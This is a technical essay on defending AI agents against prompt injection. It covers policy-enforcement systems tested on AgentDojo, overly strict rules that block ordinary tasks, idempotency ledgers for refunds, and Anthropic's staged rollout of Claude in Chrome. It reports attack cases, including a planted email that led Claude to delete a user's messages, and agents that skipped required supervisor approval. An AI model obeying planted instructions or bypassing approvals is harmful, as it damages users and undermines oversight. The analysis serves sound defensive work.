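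*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft general rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. A program called a logic solver then searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would violate a stated safety condition. Administrators review the result before anyone uses it. While the agent works, a language model sorts details, such as where an argument came from, into fixed categories, and ordinary code applies the rules to them.

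All three teams used AgentDojo, a test suite in which an agent handles office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Each cell in the last two rows gives the figure without the system, then with it.

| | ToolFence | FORGE | ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | A model, for each request | A developer, or a model translating English | A model, with a solver and human review |
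| What the software checks | Tool, values, origins, stage of the task, number of uses | The action and everything that may have influenced it | Fixed categories describing the action and its context |
| Model in this AgentDojo test | Qwen3-max | GPT-4o, with the user's request repeated | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
| Attack success | 21.2% → 0.0% | 14.1% → 0.9% | 6.1% → 0.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 66.3% → 64.3% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 87.8% → 75.5% |

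These columns do not show which system is best. Attack rates without any protection range from 6% to 21% because the teams used different models and attacks, and ActGov's team tested on only half of the cases after using the other half to develop its rules. Results for CaMeL, an older defence, also vary with the set-up. Qwen3-max completed 43% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks under CaMeL in Li and colleagues' tests, while other models completed between 18% and 31% under an adapted version in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Each team also ran the competing systems itself, which tends to favour its own.

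Comparisons within one experiment are fairer than comparisons across experiments. Palumbo and colleagues tested a simple filter that picks a list of tool names for each request. With the filter, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73% of ordinary tasks. With FORGE's finer rules, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 63% of tasks. In ToolFence's experiment, however, a smaller share of attacks succeeded under the finer policy than under a filter of this type, and the agent also completed more tasks, 64% against 48%.

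The ability to add permissions during a task, which FORGE lacks, may explain the difference. When Li and colleagues switched this ability off in the Llama test, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44% to 36%, below the 40% the agent completed with no defence. A precise list seems to keep the agent from completing many tasks mainly when its omissions can't be corrected in time.

However, attackers can exploit the process of adding permissions. Some attacks spread their instructions over many records so that a harmful step looks necessary for the job, and the reviewing model may approve it. In a suite of these longer attacks, 29% succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, compared with 76% without a defence.

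### Legitimate tasks that the rules block

On AgentDyn, a less predictable suite, ActGov cut attack success with DeepSeek-v4-pro from 8.6% to 0.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 77% to 60%. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack, the policy would prevent about 8 successful attacks over 100,000 tasks and leave about 16,700 more tasks unfinished. That is a bad tradeoff for an agent that sorts bug reports, where an employee can undo most mistakes, but it could be a good one for an agent that makes large bank transfers, especially if a person can finish the blocked tasks.

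Allowlists block much more ordinary work when the agent's tasks change. Zhang and colleagues applied the rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn without revision. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks. A team that gives its agent a new set of tools should therefore expect to revise the rules, even if there have been few incidents, because a low number of incidents doesn't show that the old rules still let the agent do its work.

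Enforcement can also help an agent finish its work. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service suite τ-bench. The agents had the company's rules in their prompt whether or not FORGE enforced them. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on airline tasks. When FORGE refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can correct the request.

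The same thing happened in a system that researches drug side effects. Its agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before consulting a government database, and they skipped this step in all 15 trials without FORGE. With FORGE, they received a refusal, asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were still correct, and the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, question the usual way of counting lost tasks. Their argument is that researchers compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one whose every action goes through. In practice, a careful company would make people approve the unprotected agent's risky actions. The paper, which comes mostly from researchers at Microsoft, proposes a measure that puts both agents on the same footing. For n tasks,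 let vᵢ be the number of actions in task i that need a person's approval. Then

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n.

Suppose a protected agent completes 6 of 10 tasks alone, 8 with at most one approval each, and 9 with unlimited approvals. Its TCR@0 is 0.6, its TCR@1 is 0.8, and its TCR with no limit is 0.9. If an unprotected agent also completes 9 when all its actions run without approval, the usual comparison shows a loss of three tasks. But the protected agent can complete the same nine with enough approvals, and the unprotected agent would need approvals too if its company took ordinary precautions.

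### Policies that are wrong

All these systems enforce a policy's mistakes as reliably as its correct rules. If a developer forgets to restrict the recipient of a refund, FORGE will pay the account given in the message every time. A model that translates the policy into rules can leave out a clause or add a rule that nobody wanted. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a written requirement. These checks can catch translation errors, but not requirements the company never wrote down.

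ActGov's solver has a similar gap. It can prove that the rules satisfy the safety conditions it is given, but it can't propose a missing condition. It also assumes that the facts are right. If the language model wrongly records that an account number came from the user, the verified rules will produce the wrong decision.

In ActGov's tests, automatically written policies tended to be too strict. Zhang and colleagues had three models write policies for AgentDyn without human review. All three policies kept attack success below 1%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from 28% to 53%. The human-reviewed policy reached 60%. Human review may have helped, but that policy also came from a stronger model, with more rounds of revision and more examples.

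People can read and fix a wrong policy more easily than a badly behaved model. A developer can also run a new policy in shadow mode first, to find any ordinary refunds it would refuse before customers are affected. ToolFence makes this harder because each request gets its own policy, which nobody reviews beforehand. But a mistake in one of those policies may affect only one request, whereas a mistake in a fixed policy affects every request until somebody notices.

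### Approvals that people stop reading

The obvious remedy for an overly strict rule is to ask a person for approval, but this risks approval fatigue, the careless clicking that Silverlock warns about. Li and colleagues, citing an Anthropic post about its coding agent, write that users accept the vast majority of permission requests. That alone does not prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also accept 99 of 100 requests if 99 were harmless. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to insert harmful requests and count how many of them users catch.

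An allowlist can reduce the number of approvals an agent needs by letting through actions that clearly satisfy the policy. Kolluri and colleagues found that a basic allowlist system needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals on AgentDojo than one that required approval for every consequential action, and completed just as many tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policy into account when planning, reduced approvals by a further factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier system.

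Prudentia can ask the user to approve data instead of individual actions. Suppose a user receives an email with ten things to do and asks the agent to do them. Because the email comes from outside, each action would normally need approval. Prudentia can ask the user once whether the email is trustworthy and then carry out all ten. This is a clear improvement if the user reads the email properly. If she doesn't, and a stranger has added an eleventh instruction, the agent can carry that out without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for releasing private information, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the particular case.

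These experiments count the approvals an agent needs and assume that the person grants every request. They cannot measure whether people read the remaining requests more carefully, which is the main reason to want fewer requests.

### Permitted calls that are still mistakes

Even a correct and precise allowlist can't determine whether a permitted action is the right one. In Uppala's follow-up, the proxy hid every forbidden tool, but Llama still tried to call a tool for 71 of the 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. The proxy had no basis for refusing a permitted tool that was useless for the job.

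The five unauthorised calls that ToolFence's finest-grained rules accepted all came from one banking task. The user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the number came from a permitted source. The rule therefore accepted the payment, as designed, even though the money would have gone to the attacker. The software that Uchibeke describes judges each call separately, so it would also miss a series of small transfers that together exceed a limit.

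FORGE has a different gap in that it checks tool calls but not the agent's final answer. After Palumbo and colleagues discounted attacks whose tool calls FORGE had fully blocked, the few that still succeeded involved what the agent wrote in that answer. The shop's agent could likewise promise a customer a refund that the harness would block it from paying.

The refund to the original card passed every check in the table, but it could still be wrong. Perhaps only the kettle's lid arrived broken, and the agent misread the customer's request for a new one. The order, the amount and the card would all be correct, but the shop would have refunded a kettle she meant to keep. Having the customer press a button to confirm the refund would probably catch this misunderstanding, but not a lie about the kettle.

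## Cloudflare's action ledger and payment interfaces: stopping an action from happening twice

The rules for the kettle refund allowed the agent one refund per conversation. To enforce that limit, the harness must determine whether the agent has already issued a refund, which may not be possible after a timeout.

### Timeouts and layers of retries

*Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, Leach's post for the payment company Stripe, describes three ways a request can fail. The connection can fail before the request arrives, the receiver can stop partway through the work, or the receiver can finish but lose the connection before it replies. A caller that couldn't connect can safely try again. If the connection broke during the exchange, the caller often can't tell whether the action happened.

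Suppose a shop's agent requests 10,000 refunds of $40 each, and 2% of the requests time out after the payment company has paid. If the harness retries each of these once and the payment company treats every retry as a new request, the shop pays 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 refunds twice and loses 200 × $40 = $8,000. The shop could avoid this loss by never retrying, but if another 1% of requests fail before payment, 100 customers would not get their refunds.

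According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives. Making sure the action happens exactly once is harder.

An agent makes this even harder because it can retry at several layers. Stripe's Ruby library automatically resends failed requests to Stripe. The harness may then run the whole refund tool again, and a workflow system may restart the task after a crash. The model can also decide to try again. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that software should pass errors from outside services to the model so that it can correct itself and "retry with adjusted parameters". If the library makes up to three attempts, the harness runs the tool up to three times and the model requests the refund twice, one refund can produce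 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 payment requests. A customer who has heard nothing may also write again, which starts a new conversation and restarts the count of attempts.

Giving up on a call doesn't necessarily stop it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, closing the connection cancels the request. The server "should" then stop work as soon as is practical, but it isn't required to, and it may make a payment before it stops.

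### Reserving a key before acting

A developer can prevent most duplicates with an action ledger, a durable record that the harness consults before each action. For order 5117, the harness would do the following:

1. Derive a key that identifies this refund, such as `refund:5117:kettle`.
2. Reserve the key by adding a row to the ledger with the status "pending". The database must refuse to add another row with the same key.
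3. Request the refund from the payment company and send the same key with the request.
4. Save the reply in the row and change the status to "settled".
5. If the key is already in the ledger when a request arrives, skip the payment. Return the saved reply if the row is settled, and report an unknown outcome if it is still pending.

The check has to come before the action, because a later check can't prevent a duplicate. Checking afterwards is the most common mistake, according to tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), a blog post on agents and retries.

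The reservation also has to be atomic, meaning that the database checks for the key and adds the row in one indivisible operation. If the harness looked for the key and then added it in a separate step, two copies of the same request could arrive five milliseconds apart, both lookups could find nothing, and the harness would pay twice. Common databases have a command that adds a row only if its key is new, so only one copy of the request can reserve the key.

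Each key should cover a single action. An AWS library for preventing repeats treats a whole function as one operation, so AWS suggests splitting up a function that does several things. If one function pays a refund and then emails the customer, and it crashes between the two steps, running it again would repeat the refund, while skipping it would leave the email unsent.

### Stripe's idempotency keys

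The ledger is on the shop's side, and Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a safeguard on the receiver's side. The caller attaches a key of up to 255 characters to a request that creates or changes something. In v1 of its interface, Stripe saves its response to the first request with that key and returns the same response to any repeat. If the confirmation of the kettle refund gets lost, the harness can resend the request with the same key and receive the original confirmation, without the customer getting a second $40.

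This would prevent all 200 duplicates in the earlier example if every retry carried the original key. But if a library creates a new key each time the harness runs the tool, only the library's own retries share a key. A retry by the harness would get a new one, and Stripe would pay again. The key therefore has to come from the outermost layer that might retry.

When a request reuses a key, Stripe compares its details with those of the original request and returns an error if they differ. If the agent requests a $60 refund with the key it used for the $40 refund, Stripe doesn't issue another refund.

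The saved response can also be an error. Suppose the first attempt ends with a 500, the general code for a server fault. Under v1, each retry with the same key returns the same 500, even if Stripe has since repaired the fault. The harness can get a different response by using a new key, but Stripe will treat that as a new request, so the harness should first check whether the refund already exists.

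Stripe may delete a v1 key once it is at least 24 hours old, and it then treats a later request with that key as new. Suppose the confirmation gets lost on Friday afternoon and the harness leaves the case for an employee, who presses "retry" on Monday morning. The harness sends the same key, but Stripe may have deleted it, so the customer may get another $40. The shop should keep its own ledger rows for much longer than a day and look up the refund before any late retry.

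Under v2, when a request is repeated, Stripe doesn't redo work that succeeded, but it tries to complete work that failed or only partly succeeded and returns an updated response. Retrying a request to find out what happened may therefore complete the payment, which is a problem if an employee has refunded the customer another way in the meantime.

Other payment companies have different rules. Primer ignores a repeat of a request it has already processed and returns a 409 error instead of the earlier result (*Idempotency Key*). AWS advises callers to treat such an error as a success, because it usually means that the first attempt worked. A model could easily misread the error and tell the customer that her refund failed, so the harness should translate the reply before the model sees it. Adyen limits keys to 64 characters, so a long key that works with Stripe may not work there. *The Idempotency-Key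 HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a common way to send the key, but it is a draft standard.

### Cloudflare's action ledger

Cloudflare's *Actions* describes a ledger built into Think, the company's software for building agents. A developer can declare an idempotency key for a tool. Think then writes a pending row under that key, runs the tool's code and saves the result. With the default settings, a later call with the same key has these effects:

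| What happened to the earlier call | Row in the ledger | Effect of a later call |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded | Settled | Think returns the saved result |
| It returned an error or timed out, by default after 30 seconds | Deleted | The code runs again |
| The process died less than five minutes ago | Pending | Think reports that the action is pending |
| The process died more than five minutes ago | Pending | The code runs again |

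The ledger works well when a repeat follows a success, as with a duplicate incoming message, but it gives no protection after a timeout. If the payment company pays after 29 seconds and its reply takes another two, Think has already deleted the row by the time the reply arrives. The model receives an error and may request the refund again, which would run the code again. The shop then pays $80 unless the code sends the payment company the same key on every attempt. Cloudflare promises only that the action happens at most once "on the happy path", meaning when nothing goes wrong partway.

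Declaring a key also permits Think to rerun the action after a crash, because Cloudflare treats the key as the developer's assurance that a rerun is safe. But a developer may well have declared the key because running the action twice would be harmful. Developers can turn off these reruns, and Think then always reports an unresolved action as pending.

If the developer declares no key, Think uses the tool call's identifier as the key, so it treats each new call from the model as a new action. The first example in Cloudflare's documentation is a refund tool with no key. If a developer copied it unchanged and the model requested the same refund again in a new call, Think would not block the duplicate.

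Cloudflare's documentation doesn't mention a check for changed arguments like the one Stripe has. If the agent reused the key of a settled $40 refund to request $60, it would apparently get the $40 result back. No extra money would move, but the agent might tell the customer to expect $60.

### A crash between the payment and the record

Suppose the harness writes "pending" for order 5117 and then the machine fails. It may have failed just before sending the refund request or just after the payment company paid. The ledger row is the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the ledger must treat them the same way. Retrying makes the shop pay twice if the first payment went through, but not retrying leaves the customer without a refund if it didn't.

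Changing the order of the steps doesn't help. If the harness writes "settled" before it pays, a crash between the two leaves the customer unpaid. If it writes "settled" afterwards, a crash between the two leaves the outcome unknown. The shop would need to pay the customer and update the row in a single step, but the payment is in another company's system.

When the data an action changes and the action's ledger row are in the same database, the developer can update both in one transaction, a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. For example, if the shop gives store credit instead of money, one transaction can add the credit and settle the row. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, the documentation for a tool that runs long workflows, recommends this approach for data the developer controls.

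For outside actions, the AWS tool has the developer choose whether to risk repeating a step or skipping it. By default, it runs an interrupted step again. In the other mode, it safely records the start of the step before running the code, and after an interruption it raises an error instead of running the code again. This mode limits only each attempt, so the developer must also turn off retries. Together, these settings guarantee that the step runs at most once. AWS writes in one passage that they guarantee exactly one run, but the machine could fail after recording the start and before doing anything.

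Whether to rerun the refund depends on what each error costs. Let q be the chance that the interrupted payment went through, a the amount, and c the cost to the shop of leaving the customer unpaid. The expected loss is q × a from rerunning the refund and (1 − q) × c from leaving it alone. With q = 0.9 and a = $40, these losses are $36 and 0.1c, so a rerun is cheaper only if an unpaid customer costs the shop more than $360. That seems unlikely for a kettle, because the customer can write again.

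The shop can usually avoid this gamble by getting information from outside the ledger. If the payment company supports idempotency keys, the harness can resend the request with the same key. The company then pays if it hasn't already, and otherwise returns the old result or a duplicate error. This is the best remedy because the company that moves the money also recognises the repeat.

The harness could also request a list of refunds on order 5117 from the payment company. If the list includes the $40, the harness can settle the row. If the list is empty, the company may still be processing the request, so the harness should wait and check again before it pays. To keep track of replies that never arrived, Adyen recommends webhooks, which are messages the payment company sends to the shop's server when something happens.

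An optional extension to the Model Context Protocol lets software request the result of a long-running task using the task's identifier. The protocol's July 2026 revision removed the command that listed all tasks, so if the connection breaks before the identifier arrives, the software can no longer find the task by listing them.

If no query is possible, an employee can check the payment company's records or ask the customer. Think can pause an action for hours or days until somebody approves it. If two employees approve the same paused refund, Think runs it only once. But an approval to retry is only as reliable as the employee's evidence about the first attempt, so the screen should show what the harness recorded about that attempt and link to the payment records.

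### Services that accept no key

Many email systems have no idempotency key, so the shop can't safely resend an email if the system's reply is lost. AWS recommends at-most-once steps for text messages and card charges, and that seems right for most email too. If it's unclear whether an email was sent, the harness should stop and either search the sent-mail folder automatically or have somebody check it.

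The best choice depends on the message. A customer who gets two copies of "your refund is on its way" may be mildly confused, so a shop could reasonably accept a duplicate to make sure that she gets the news. But a supplier who gets two copies of an order for 50 kettles may send 100. The harness can reduce this risk by putting the same purchase-order number in every copy of an order, so the supplier can recognise a repeat. An idempotency key would let software catch the duplicate, but here the supplier's staff have to notice it, and they may miss it.

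Munjal, in slides for a conference on the Model Context Protocol, recommends an outbox for email. The harness saves the email in the same transaction as the change it reports, and a separate program sends it later. If the transaction fails, neither is saved, so the customer doesn't get a message about a change that never happened. The outbox also stops the agent from queuing the email twice if the database requires a unique key. The sending program can still crash after it sends the email but before it marks it as sent, so the developer has to choose between risking a duplicate and risking an omission.

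Sometimes the developer can redesign the action so that it is safe to repeat. Munjal contrasts setting a quantity to 7, which is safe to repeat, with adding to it. Setting the stock of kettles can still overwrite a sale that happened between the two attempts, so the database should also check that the stock hasn't changed since the agent read it.

### Keys from arguments and keys from workflow steps

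Developers disagree about where the key should come from. Under CLI Agent Spec, a set of guidelines for command-line tools that agents use, the agent computes the key from the operation and its inputs. The same request then always gets the same key, even if a different process sends it. The AWS library that treats a function as one operation also takes its key from the request's content.

In contrast, tianpan.co derives the key from the action's position in the workflow. The AWS workflow tool similarly generates the key inside a step and saves it. After a crash, the tool reruns the program from the beginning, using saved results for the steps it has finished. A random key generated outside a step would change on each rerun, so the payment company would treat the repeated request as new.

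A key computed from all the arguments can fail to identify a reworded retry as a duplicate. Suppose the agent requests a $40 refund on order 5117 with the reason "kettle arrived broken", and the confirmation gets lost. The agent tries again with the reason "damaged in transit", which produces a new key, and the shop pays twice. The developer can prevent this by computing the key from only the order and the amount, so that both requests have the same key.

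But this shorter key would block a refund the shop owes. Suppose order 5130 contained two $40 kettles, and the customer reports one broken on Monday and the other on Wednesday. Both refunds have the same order number, amount and card, so on Wednesday the ledger returns Monday's result and pays nothing. Malcolm Featonby, an AWS engineer, made a similar point in an article announced in AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2021). In a passage saved on Hypothesis, a web annotation service, he notes that a customer may want to rent two identical servers. Amazon therefore prefers that the caller supply an identifier showing which requests are duplicates.

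A key from the workflow step handles the two kettles correctly, because each refund is a separate step. It also handles an automatic retry within a step. But it can fail when the model decides again to request the same refund, because the workflow may treat that decision as a new step with a new key. A programmer sets the sequence of steps in ordinary software beforehand, but an agent chooses some of its steps as it runs, so its position in the workflow is a less reliable sign of what it intended.

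| Source of the key | Reworded retry of one refund | Two intended refunds of $40 |
|---|---|---|
| All arguments | Pays twice | Pays only one if the wording is the same |
| Order and amount | Pays once | Pays only one |
| Workflow step | Pays twice if the retry is a new step | Pays both |
| Claim number for each broken item | Pays once | Pays both |

The claim number works in both examples, but only if the shop's software files each complaint under the right claim. Cloudflare similarly recommends a stable identifier from the business, such as an order number or the identifier of an incoming message, and warns against timestamps and random values. Neither of those identifiers would always work here, because two kettles in one order share an order number, and two messages about the same kettle have different message identifiers.

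The shop's software should issue the claim number before the agent requests any money. If the model generated the number itself, it might generate a new one for a retry. When a customer writes again, a person or system still has to decide whether she means the same kettle. A form that makes her select the item would settle that in most cases.

### The Model Context Protocol's idempotent hint

The Model Context Protocol gives each request an identifier, but a receiver can't use it to recognise a retry. Under the July 2026 revision, a broken connection loses the request in progress, and the software must send it again with a new identifier. A tool that pays refunds would therefore receive two requests that appear unrelated.

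The protocol has no standard field for an idempotency key. In March, MarlzRana (2026) proposed in *wip* that the field be added to one of the protocol's software kits. A maintainer closed the proposal the same day because the kit can't include fields that the specification lacks, and said the protocol's developers had deferred the question to a later proposal. The July list of changes doesn't include one either. In May, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), that the protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that developers often overlook it.

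Developers can add the key as an ordinary tool argument, as Munjal advises. The harness should fill in this argument, for the same reason that the model shouldn't write claim numbers.

The Model Context Protocol does have an idempotent label, `idempotentHint`. The protocol's post on tool labels gives "Safe to retry on failure" as an example of how software might use it.

The label doesn't change what the tool does. Suppose a server labels `issue_refund` as idempotent, but its code pays $40 on every call. A harness that trusts the label will retry after a timeout, and the customer will get $80. A false label is worse than none, because without it a cautious harness would have stopped and looked up the refund. The protocol requires software to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and its C# documentation warns against using labels from untrusted servers to make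 decisions about tool use.

Even an accurate label applies only to calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't guarantee that a retry is safe if the model has changed the reason for the refund.

A developer can test the claim on a dummy payment service before connecting the tool to a real one. The dummy service makes a payment with invented money but withholds its reply, and the developer lets the harness retry and counts the payments. Further runs can stop the harness after the payment is made but before it is recorded, send two copies of a request at the same moment, or have the model reword its retry. Each run should end with one payment or a clear report that the outcome is unknown. The developer should repeat the tests when the server changes because, as the NSA points out, a change in a server's behaviour may go unnoticed.

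### Wrong actions that happen only once

A key can stop a repeated action but not a wrong one, and it can also block a correction. If the agent refunds $4 instead of $40 and tries to fix the mistake by requesting $40 under the same key, Stripe returns an error because the amount has changed, and Cloudflare's ledger would apparently return the result of the $4 refund. To refund the missing $36, the shop needs a separate action with its own key and a check that the two refunds together don't exceed what the customer paid.

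## Opening access in steps: a browser agent and proposed readiness levels

The shop's allowlist and ledger limit the kinds of mistake its agent can make, but the developer still has to decide how many real cases to give the agent and how often it must ask before acting. One approach is to widen access in stages, each with fixed tools, data and limits, and a criterion for moving to the next. Anthropic has publicly widened access step by step with Claude in Chrome, a browser extension first called Claude for Chrome. It lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the accounts the user is logged in to. An attacker may have planted instructions in any page Claude opens.

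### Who could use Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude in Chrome to manage calendars, draft replies to emails and handle routine expense reports. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the company then opened a pilot to 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its paid plans. It looked for people who were comfortable with an agent acting in their browser and whose set-ups were not safety-critical. The table combines Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) with a later announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

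| Date | Who could use it | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First version |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, saved prompts |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | New default model, work across several tabs |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, one approval for a whole plan |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, still as a beta | Recorded workflows, site lists for company administrators |
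| 2026 | General availability on all paid plans | Actions without approval, checked by a classifier |

Anthropic ran a live pilot because internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the attacks they encounter. Limiting the pilot to 1,000 users also means that a serious flaw would affect far fewer accounts than if every paid plan had access. But a flaw could still affect people who didn't volunteer for the pilot, such as those the users email.

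Most of these steps changed both the users and the features. On 29 September Anthropic admitted the rest of the waitlist, switched the default model to Sonnet 4.5 and let the agent work across several tabs. On 15 October it changed the default model again, to Haiku 4.5. If unsafe actions had become more common that month, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible. Adding users increases the number of mistakes and adding permissions can make each one worse, so a developer who wants to learn from a stage should not do both at once.

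At launch, Anthropic wanted to get attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. It gave no number, just as OpenAI gave none for restoring internet access. The pilot grew from 1,000 to 10,000 users in 21 days, and the release notes for that step list new features but no new attack figures. The November step is easier to assess because Anthropic published test results and said the improvements had informed its decision.

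### Blocked sites and required confirmations

In the pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated content. Users could grant or revoke access to individual sites, and Claude asked before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. An experimental autonomous mode asked less often but kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that it has probably not caught every site in its blocked categories, and any site it missed remains accessible to the agent. Since December 2025, administrators on Team and Enterprise plans have been able to set their own allowlists.

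Willison (2025), the programmer who warned about agents that combine private data with untrusted text, called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen but still expected it to fail. He thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these security risks. Anthropic has since moved many of the decisions from users to software. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the extension's side panel now starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which a classifier compares each proposed action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. Users can instead approve each action themselves or choose "Skip all approvals", which turns the check off.

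Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists four kinds of action that need the user's explicit approval in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering sensitive information and deleting things permanently. It also warns that nothing automatically checks the agent's actions in "Skip all approvals" mode. The guide doesn't explain what enforces the four approvals in that mode, so they may depend partly on the model requesting them.

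Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about purchases. In the pilot, Claude could buy something after the user confirmed, and *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, from August 2026, still describes a confirmation step. But the permissions guide prohibits purchases in every mode. The documentation is also inconsistent about financial sites. The safety page says Claude can open them with permission, while a troubleshooting page lists them as blocked by default. A company that needs to know whether its employees' agents can spend money should test this on a dummy shop and add the sites it worries about to its own blocklist.

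### Attack tests at launch and later

Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Each case included planted instructions that Claude would come across during an ordinary task. In one, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

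Anthropic ran all the tests in autonomous mode. The new defences reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. In a separate set of tests covering four types of attack specific to browsers, such as hidden form fields and instructions in the title of a tab, the defences reduced it from 35.7% to 0%. The second result is good evidence about those four types, but little evidence about other types.

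One attack in nine therefore still succeeded when the first 1,000 users got the extension. The rate among ordinary users was probably lower, because the usual confirmations gave them a chance to stop an attack. The 11.2% figure also doesn't measure how often users were harmed, which depends partly on how many of the pages they visited contained an attack.

For the November test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tried and combined known techniques, with 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, counting only those the model encountered.

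| Model | No added safeguards | Safeguards from the August launch | Safeguards from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The November safeguards helped much more than changing the model did, but Anthropic still described a 1% rate as a meaningful risk.

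By the time the browser agent became generally available, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards, so the company retired that test. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people paid to find ways past a system's defences. Without added safeguards, 17.6% of these attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With detectors that scan web content and the classifier that checks actions, none succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

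Attack success rates depend heavily on the test. With the best safeguards of November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.4% of the time in the November test and 16.7% in the new one. The new test used stronger attacks, but its settings and grading also differed, so the attacks may not account for the whole gap. Still, a developer who had promoted the agent because its rate was below 2% would have relied too heavily on that rate as a measure of the risk from real attackers.

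The safety page also reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 on an internal test that combines known techniques. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.08% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would still have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The five levels of CAGE-1

Claude could click and type on real sites from the first day of the pilot, and Anthropic then widened access largely by admitting more people. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a scheme in which companies widen the agent's permissions instead. The right-hand column of the table below applies this scheme to the shop.

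| Level | What the agent may do | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Experimental | Work in a sandbox, with no production access, sensitive data or state-changing tools | Answers invented customers |
| 1: Assisted | Retrieve and summarise approved information | Summarises order 5117 for an employee |
| 2: Supervised | Prepare actions that a person must approve | Drafts the $40 refund, which an employee releases |
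| 3: Controlled | Carry out limited actions within set rules | Pays refunds of up to $50 to the original card |
| 4: Assured | Run approved workflows under continuous monitoring, with records that allow replay | Handles a complaint from the first message to the closing email |

Sure advises most companies to begin at Levels 1 and 2. A strict reading of Level 0 would rule out even a dummy refund tool, so the agent would first practise refunds on real orders at Level 2. Sure probably means to rule out only tools that change production systems. Either way, a developer should let the agent use dummy versions of its tools at Level 0.

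Reviewers decide whether an agent is ready by scoring it from 0 to 4 on twelve aspects, including authority, tool safety and behaviour on failure. A score of 1 means a control depends on manual work, 3 means software enforces it, and 4 means the company can also monitor it and replay past decisions. An agent should score at least 3 on high-risk aspects before it goes into production.

In Sure's main example, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment to a known vendor. Company policy requires a second approval for payments above $50,000, and nobody has given one. The agent's software should hold the payment and record who asked, which rule applied and why the payment stopped. Reviewers then add the approval and run the same request again, and the payment should go through. The second run is needed because a system that refused every payment would pass the first.

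These scores describe an agent's controls but don't measure how often it makes mistakes. An agent could follow every rule at Level 3 and leave a complete record, yet still refund a kettle that the customer wanted to keep. CAGE-1 is also a proposal by a single author. It gives scores with and without the framework's controls, but Sure describes the cases as illustrative scenarios, so the improvement is not a measured result. Sure suggests trying the framework on three to five agents before adopting it widely.

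### Shadow mode in a 90-day plan

CAGE-1 has no separate level for shadow mode. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, make it the centre of a 90-day plan for a small or medium-sized company's first agent:

- Days 1–45: the company names the people responsible, chooses a process, and approves the data and tools the agent may use.
- Days 46–70: the agent runs in shadow mode.
- Days 71–85: the agent handles live cases, with a person approving even the standard ones, and staff test the switch that shuts it down.
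- Days 86–90: managers decide whether to go further.

In the shop, an employee would read each refund request and decide as usual. The agent would read the same message, look up the same order and request whatever refund it chose. The harness would store that request without sending it to the payment company. The employee shouldn't see the agent's answer before deciding, or the two might agree only because the employee copied the agent.

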